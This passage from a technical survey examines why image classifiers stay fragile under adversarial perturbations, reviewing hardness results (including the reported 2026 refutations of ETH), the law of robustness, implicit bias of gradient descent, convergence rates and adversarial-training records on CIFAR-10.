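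They prove that this takes exponentially many statistical queries. A statistical query asks for the average of some function over the data, to a stated precision. Gradient descent learns this way, because each gradient is an average over examples. The bound needs no unproven assumption, but it covers only algorithms that use such averages, which excludes nearest-neighbour methods, for example. In 2018, the only problems they knew of that had an exponential bound of this kind but could still be solved efficiently by another method involved linear equations over finite fields.

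Bubeck, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators*, removed the restriction to statistical queries by using a classification task based on cryptography. One class consists of random bits, and the other consists of output from the Blum–Blum–Shub generator, which looks random to anyone who doesn't know the two prime factors of a large number. An extra coordinate again reveals the label, and once the attacker has changed it, telling the classes apart requires breaking the generator. The generator is secure under the quadratic residuosity assumption, which says that without the factors no efficient algorithm can tell squares from certain non-squares in arithmetic modulo the large number. A robust classifier exists because the generator can produce only a tiny share of all possible strings, so a random string is almost always far from all of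 them.

The paper also states that anyone who knows the factors can compute such a classifier efficiently. Degwekar, Nakkiran and Vaikuntanathan (2019) found in *Computational Limitations in Robust Classification and Win-Win Results* that this holds only for very small perturbations. Someone who knows the factors can recognise an exact output of the generator. But if an attacker has flipped some bits, the known method has to try every possible correction, and the number of corrections grows exponentially with the number of flipped bits.

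They repaired the construction with an error-correcting code, which lets the robust classifier tolerate changes to an eighth of the bits. They also weakened the assumption, requiring only that one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to compute but hard to invert, and nearly all cryptography needs them. Another of their tasks relies on the difficulty of learning parity with noise, which means solving linear equations over bits when some of the equations are wrong. A learner in that task can generate new examples of each class but still can't classify them robustly.

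Degwekar and colleagues doubt that classifying photographs is a task for which an efficient robust classifier exists but cannot be learned efficiently. By their theorem, any such task yields a one-way function and, with some further natural properties, a weak form of public-key encryption. They would be very surprised if pictures of cats and dogs yielded such cryptography. However, the theorem uses a strict definition of "hard to learn", in which a single efficient attacker defeats every efficient learner. Learning a robust classifier from photographs could be hard in a milder sense without yielding any cryptography.

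### Which hardness assumptions survived 2026?

Some results on robust learning relied on the exponential time hypothesis (ETH), which turned out to be false. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true or false for $v$ variables satisfies a list of conditions with three variables each. It said that every algorithm needs time $2^{cv}$ for some $c > 0$. OpenAI refuted it in October 2026 with an algorithm whose running time, according to Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), is a polynomial multiplied by

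$$2^{O(v\log\log v/\sqrt{\log v})}.$$

Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives a separate refutation.

This also undermines a lower bound for linear classifiers. Diakonikolas, Kane and Manurangsi (2020), in *The Complexity of Adversarially Robust Proper Learning of Halfspaces with Agnostic Noise*, studied how long it takes to find a linear classifier whose robust error is close to that of the best one, when even the best makes mistakes. For $\ell_\infty$ perturbations of size $\gamma$ and inputs between −1 and 1, their algorithm takes about $n^{O(1/\gamma^2)}$ time. They proved that no method that outputs a linear classifier can be much faster, assuming Gap-ETH, the hypothesis that it takes exponential time even to distinguish 3-SAT problems with a solution from those where every assignment violates a fixed share of the conditions. A fast exact algorithm for 3-SAT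 can make that distinction too, so Gap-ETH is also false. Their proof therefore no longer establishes the lower bound, although this has not given anyone a faster algorithm.

*Nearly Tight Bounds for Robust Proper Learning of Halfspaces with a Margin* (2019) proved a similar bound for Euclidean perturbations, assuming a randomised form of ETH. The refutation doesn't affect a weaker bound in the same paper, which assumes only that NP differs from RP, the class of problems that efficient randomised algorithms can solve with one-sided error.

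| Assumption | What it makes hard to learn | Effect of the refutation |
|---|---|---|
| None, for statistical queries only | Classes that differ in a secret subspace | None |
| Quadratic residuosity | Random against pseudorandom bits | None |
| One-way functions | Encoded pseudorandom bits | None |
| Learning parity with noise | Noisy codewords | None |
| NP ≠ RP | Linear classifiers close to the best, Euclidean (weaker bound) | None |
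| Randomised ETH | Linear classifiers close to the best, Euclidean | Assumption is false |
| Gap-ETH | Linear classifiers close to the best, $\ell_\infty$ | Assumption is false |

The cryptographic assumptions stand because they require only that no polynomial-time attack exists, and the new algorithms take much longer than polynomial time. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm is no better than exhaustive search for any input with fewer than $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses. A proof that P equals NP would rule out one-way functions, but P versus NP was still open in November 2026, according to Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026).

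The lost bounds were of little use for understanding image classifiers anyway. A perturbation budget of 8/255 becomes $\gamma = 0.063$ when pixels are scaled from −1 to 1, so $1/\gamma^2$ is 254, and for CIFAR-10, where $n = 3072$, $n^{254}$ is about $10^{886}$. These bounds are for the worst possible data, but gradient descent finds useful linear classifiers on real data in seconds.

### Are the networks too small?

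A network may also need more parameters to be robust than to be accurate. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, consider $N$ examples with partly random labels and a model with $p$ parameters. If the model fits the labels more closely than the randomness should allow, its Lipschitz constant is at least of order

$$\sqrt{\frac{Nd}{p}},$$

where $d$ is the dimension of the data. About $N$ parameters are enough to fit the labels, but a smooth fit takes about $Nd$. The proof assumes that the data have concentration of measure, and $d$ can be an effective dimension much lower than the number of pixels.

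For CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 images, the law implies that a smooth fit needs about 154 million parameters if $d = 3{,}072$, but only about a million if $d = 20$. Even a ResNet-18 has 11 million. Leading defences have used networks with about 267 million parameters, which is enough in either case, and they still fail on many images. The law also applies only to models that fit noise in the labels, and it gives a necessary condition for smoothness, not a sufficient one, so a network that satisfies it can still be fragile.

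A ReLU network of roughly $Nn$ parameters can be robust on $N$ well-separated training examples, where $n$ is the input dimension. But Li, Jin and colleagues (2022), in *Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult*, prove that for some well-separated classes, robust accuracy on new data requires a network whose size grows exponentially with $n$. If the data lie on a $d$-dimensional manifold, the required size grows exponentially with $d$. This would explain why adversarial training succeeds on training images and fails on test images. It's hard to say how large the effect is, because it depends heavily on $d$ and on the constant in the exponent. Estimates of $d$ for CIFAR-10 cover the range from 20 to 100. A network of size $2^{20}$, about a million, is practical, but one of size $2^{100}$, about $10^{30}$, is not. The theorem also concerns the hardest classes of this kind, and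 photographs may be easier.

### Does gradient descent prefer fragile solutions?

Even when a network is large enough to be robust and has enough data, many settings of its weights fit the training set, and training ends at one of them. For ReLU networks, theorists usually study gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. Once the loss is low enough, gradient flow tends towards a solution that satisfies the first-order conditions for minimizing the size of the weights while giving every training example a margin of at least 1. A network with small weights can still have a decision boundary close to the training examples.

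Suppose the data form 100 tight clusters, 50 in each class, with centres of length 1 that are all at right angles to one another. A network could use one hidden unit per class, whose weight vector is the sum of that class's 50 centres, or it could use a separate unit for each cluster, with a threshold of 0.5. For each class, half the sum of squared weights is about 7 with the summing unit and at least 50 with the 50 separate units. A preference for small weights therefore favours the summing network.

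That network is much more fragile. An attacker can shift an input by 0.01 along each of the 100 centres, lowering one unit's input by 0.5 and raising the other's by 0.5. This perturbation has length only 0.1, but it makes the scores tie. Small changes along the other centres don't affect the network with separate units, and no perturbation shorter than 0.5 can change its decision.

Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023) proved a general version in *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias*. When the data form $k$ nearly perpendicular clusters, gradient flow on a two-layer ReLU network leads to a classifier that is accurate on new data but can be fooled by perturbations about $1/\sqrt k$ times the length of an input. For the same data, there are networks that withstand perturbations comparable in size to the input. Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir had proved a similar result in 2022 for individual training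 points instead of clusters. DeepFool fooled a CIFAR-10 network with perturbations 2.3% of the input's length. Ignoring constants, the formula gives that size for about 1,900 clusters, and the clusters in real photographs are far from perpendicular.

*Feature Averaging* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) shows that gradient descent does learn such sums, and that more detailed labels can prevent it. If the labels identify each example's cluster, and not just its class, the network learns the clusters separately and becomes robust. Learning sums explains fragility without requiring directions that the data leaves unused, whereas the explanation from Melamed and colleagues depends on starting weights left over in those directions.

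The preference also depends on the network's activation function. Min and Vidal (2025) prove in *Gradient flow provably learns robust classifiers for orthonormal GMMs* that gradient flow finds a robust classifier for clustered data when the network uses polynomial ReLUs, which raise positive inputs to a power, instead of ordinary ReLUs. A power of 3 turns an overlap of 0.1 into 0.001, so many small overlaps no longer add up to much. These theorems show that gradient descent doesn't always produce fragile networks, but they cover only shallow networks trained on data much simpler than photographs.

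### How quickly does training reach a robust solution?

Gradient descent takes a limited number of steps, so its eventual destination may matter less than how fast it gets there. Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran (2026), in *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks*, worked this out for a network with two ReLUs and just two training points, −1 and +1. The most robust boundary is at 0. At step $t$, the learned boundary is at

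$$x^* = \frac{b_2-b_1}{w_1-w_2},$$

where $w_1$, $w_2$, $b_1$ and $b_2$ are the weights and biases of the two units. The numerator settles at a constant that depends on the starting weights, while the denominator grows only like $\ln t$. For almost every starting point that already classifies both examples correctly, the boundary therefore approaches 0 at a rate of $1/\ln t$.

In Smorodinsky and colleagues' simulations, the numerator settled at 1 or more in about 10% of the successful runs. With a numerator of 1 and their step size of 0.05, reaching a boundary at 0.1 takes a few hundred thousand steps, and reaching 0.01 takes about $10^{44}$, which they call prohibitively slow. But a boundary at 0.1 is already 90% of the best possible distance from the nearer point. Their guarantee for a finite number of steps is weaker still, placing the boundary only about 0.02 from the optimum early on.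 Slow convergence of this kind could reduce a classifier's robustness by a few per cent, but it doesn't explain why image networks fail at perturbations far smaller than a person could see.

Adversarial training changes which classifier training converges to. In *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes*, Feng and Paudice (2026) prove that if the data remain linearly separable under the worst perturbations, adversarial training of a linear classifier converges to the boundary with the largest margin on the perturbed data, for any constant step size. Earlier proofs needed step sizes that were exponentially small in the dimension.

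Convergence is slow here too. The error in the direction of the weight vector shrinks like $\ln\ln t/\ln t$, which is 0.19 after a million steps and 0.15 after a billion. Large step sizes can make the loss fall faster in ordinary logistic regression, but that advantage can disappear in adversarial training. For any number of steps, Feng and Paudice find a separable dataset on which the loss is still above a fixed positive value. This is again a worst case, because the dataset depends on the number of steps. For any fixed dataset, the loss falls roughly like $1/t$.

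### How far has adversarial training come?

The success of adversarial training shows that networks can represent much more robust classifiers than ordinary training finds, as the work on implicit bias would predict. But an implicit bias towards fragile solutions can't easily explain the fragility that remains after adversarial training, which penalises fragility directly.

The 47% that Schmidt and colleagues reported was the best published figure in 2018. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) reached 74% under AutoAttack in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. They measured how robustness depends on network size, the number of training images and the quality of generated images, then used the results to allocate their computing budget more efficiently. *MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024) raised the accuracy of Bartoldson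 and colleagues' network from 73.7% to 75.3% by suppressing small variations in its internal features after training. Bunzel still reports this as the record in 2026.

Most of the leading defences train on millions of images from diffusion models, which complicates the argument that robust training fails for lack of data. When the diffusion model was trained only on the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, its images add no information about frogs or ships beyond what the model's design contributes. Generated images therefore couldn't overcome a limit like the one Schmidt and colleagues proved, which is on the number of independent examples needed. The gains from generated images suggest that earlier adversarial training hadn't used all the information in the original photographs. New photographs may also help. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) used about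 a billion images from the web and beat the previous $\ell_\infty$ record on ImageNet by 11.4 percentage points, though its network was also much larger.

The same figures are evidence against the pure cryptographic explanation. In the cryptographic constructions, no efficient learner achieves robust accuracy much above chance, which would be 10% on CIFAR-10.

More scale alone probably won't close the gap. Bartoldson and colleagues predict from their scaling laws that robust accuracy will grow slowly and level off near 90%. They also showed people some of the images that their best network had misclassified, and estimated that human accuracy would level off near 90% too, because some perturbations within the limit change what the picture shows. The separation that Yang and colleagues measured allows 100% robust accuracy, but it's based on pixel distances rather than on what people see. A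 perturbed frog can still be closer, pixel by pixel, to every frog in the dataset than to any other animal when a person can no longer tell that it's a frog. A classifier with perfect robust accuracy at 8/255 would still have to label it a frog, so part of the gap between 75% and 100% isn't a failure of training.
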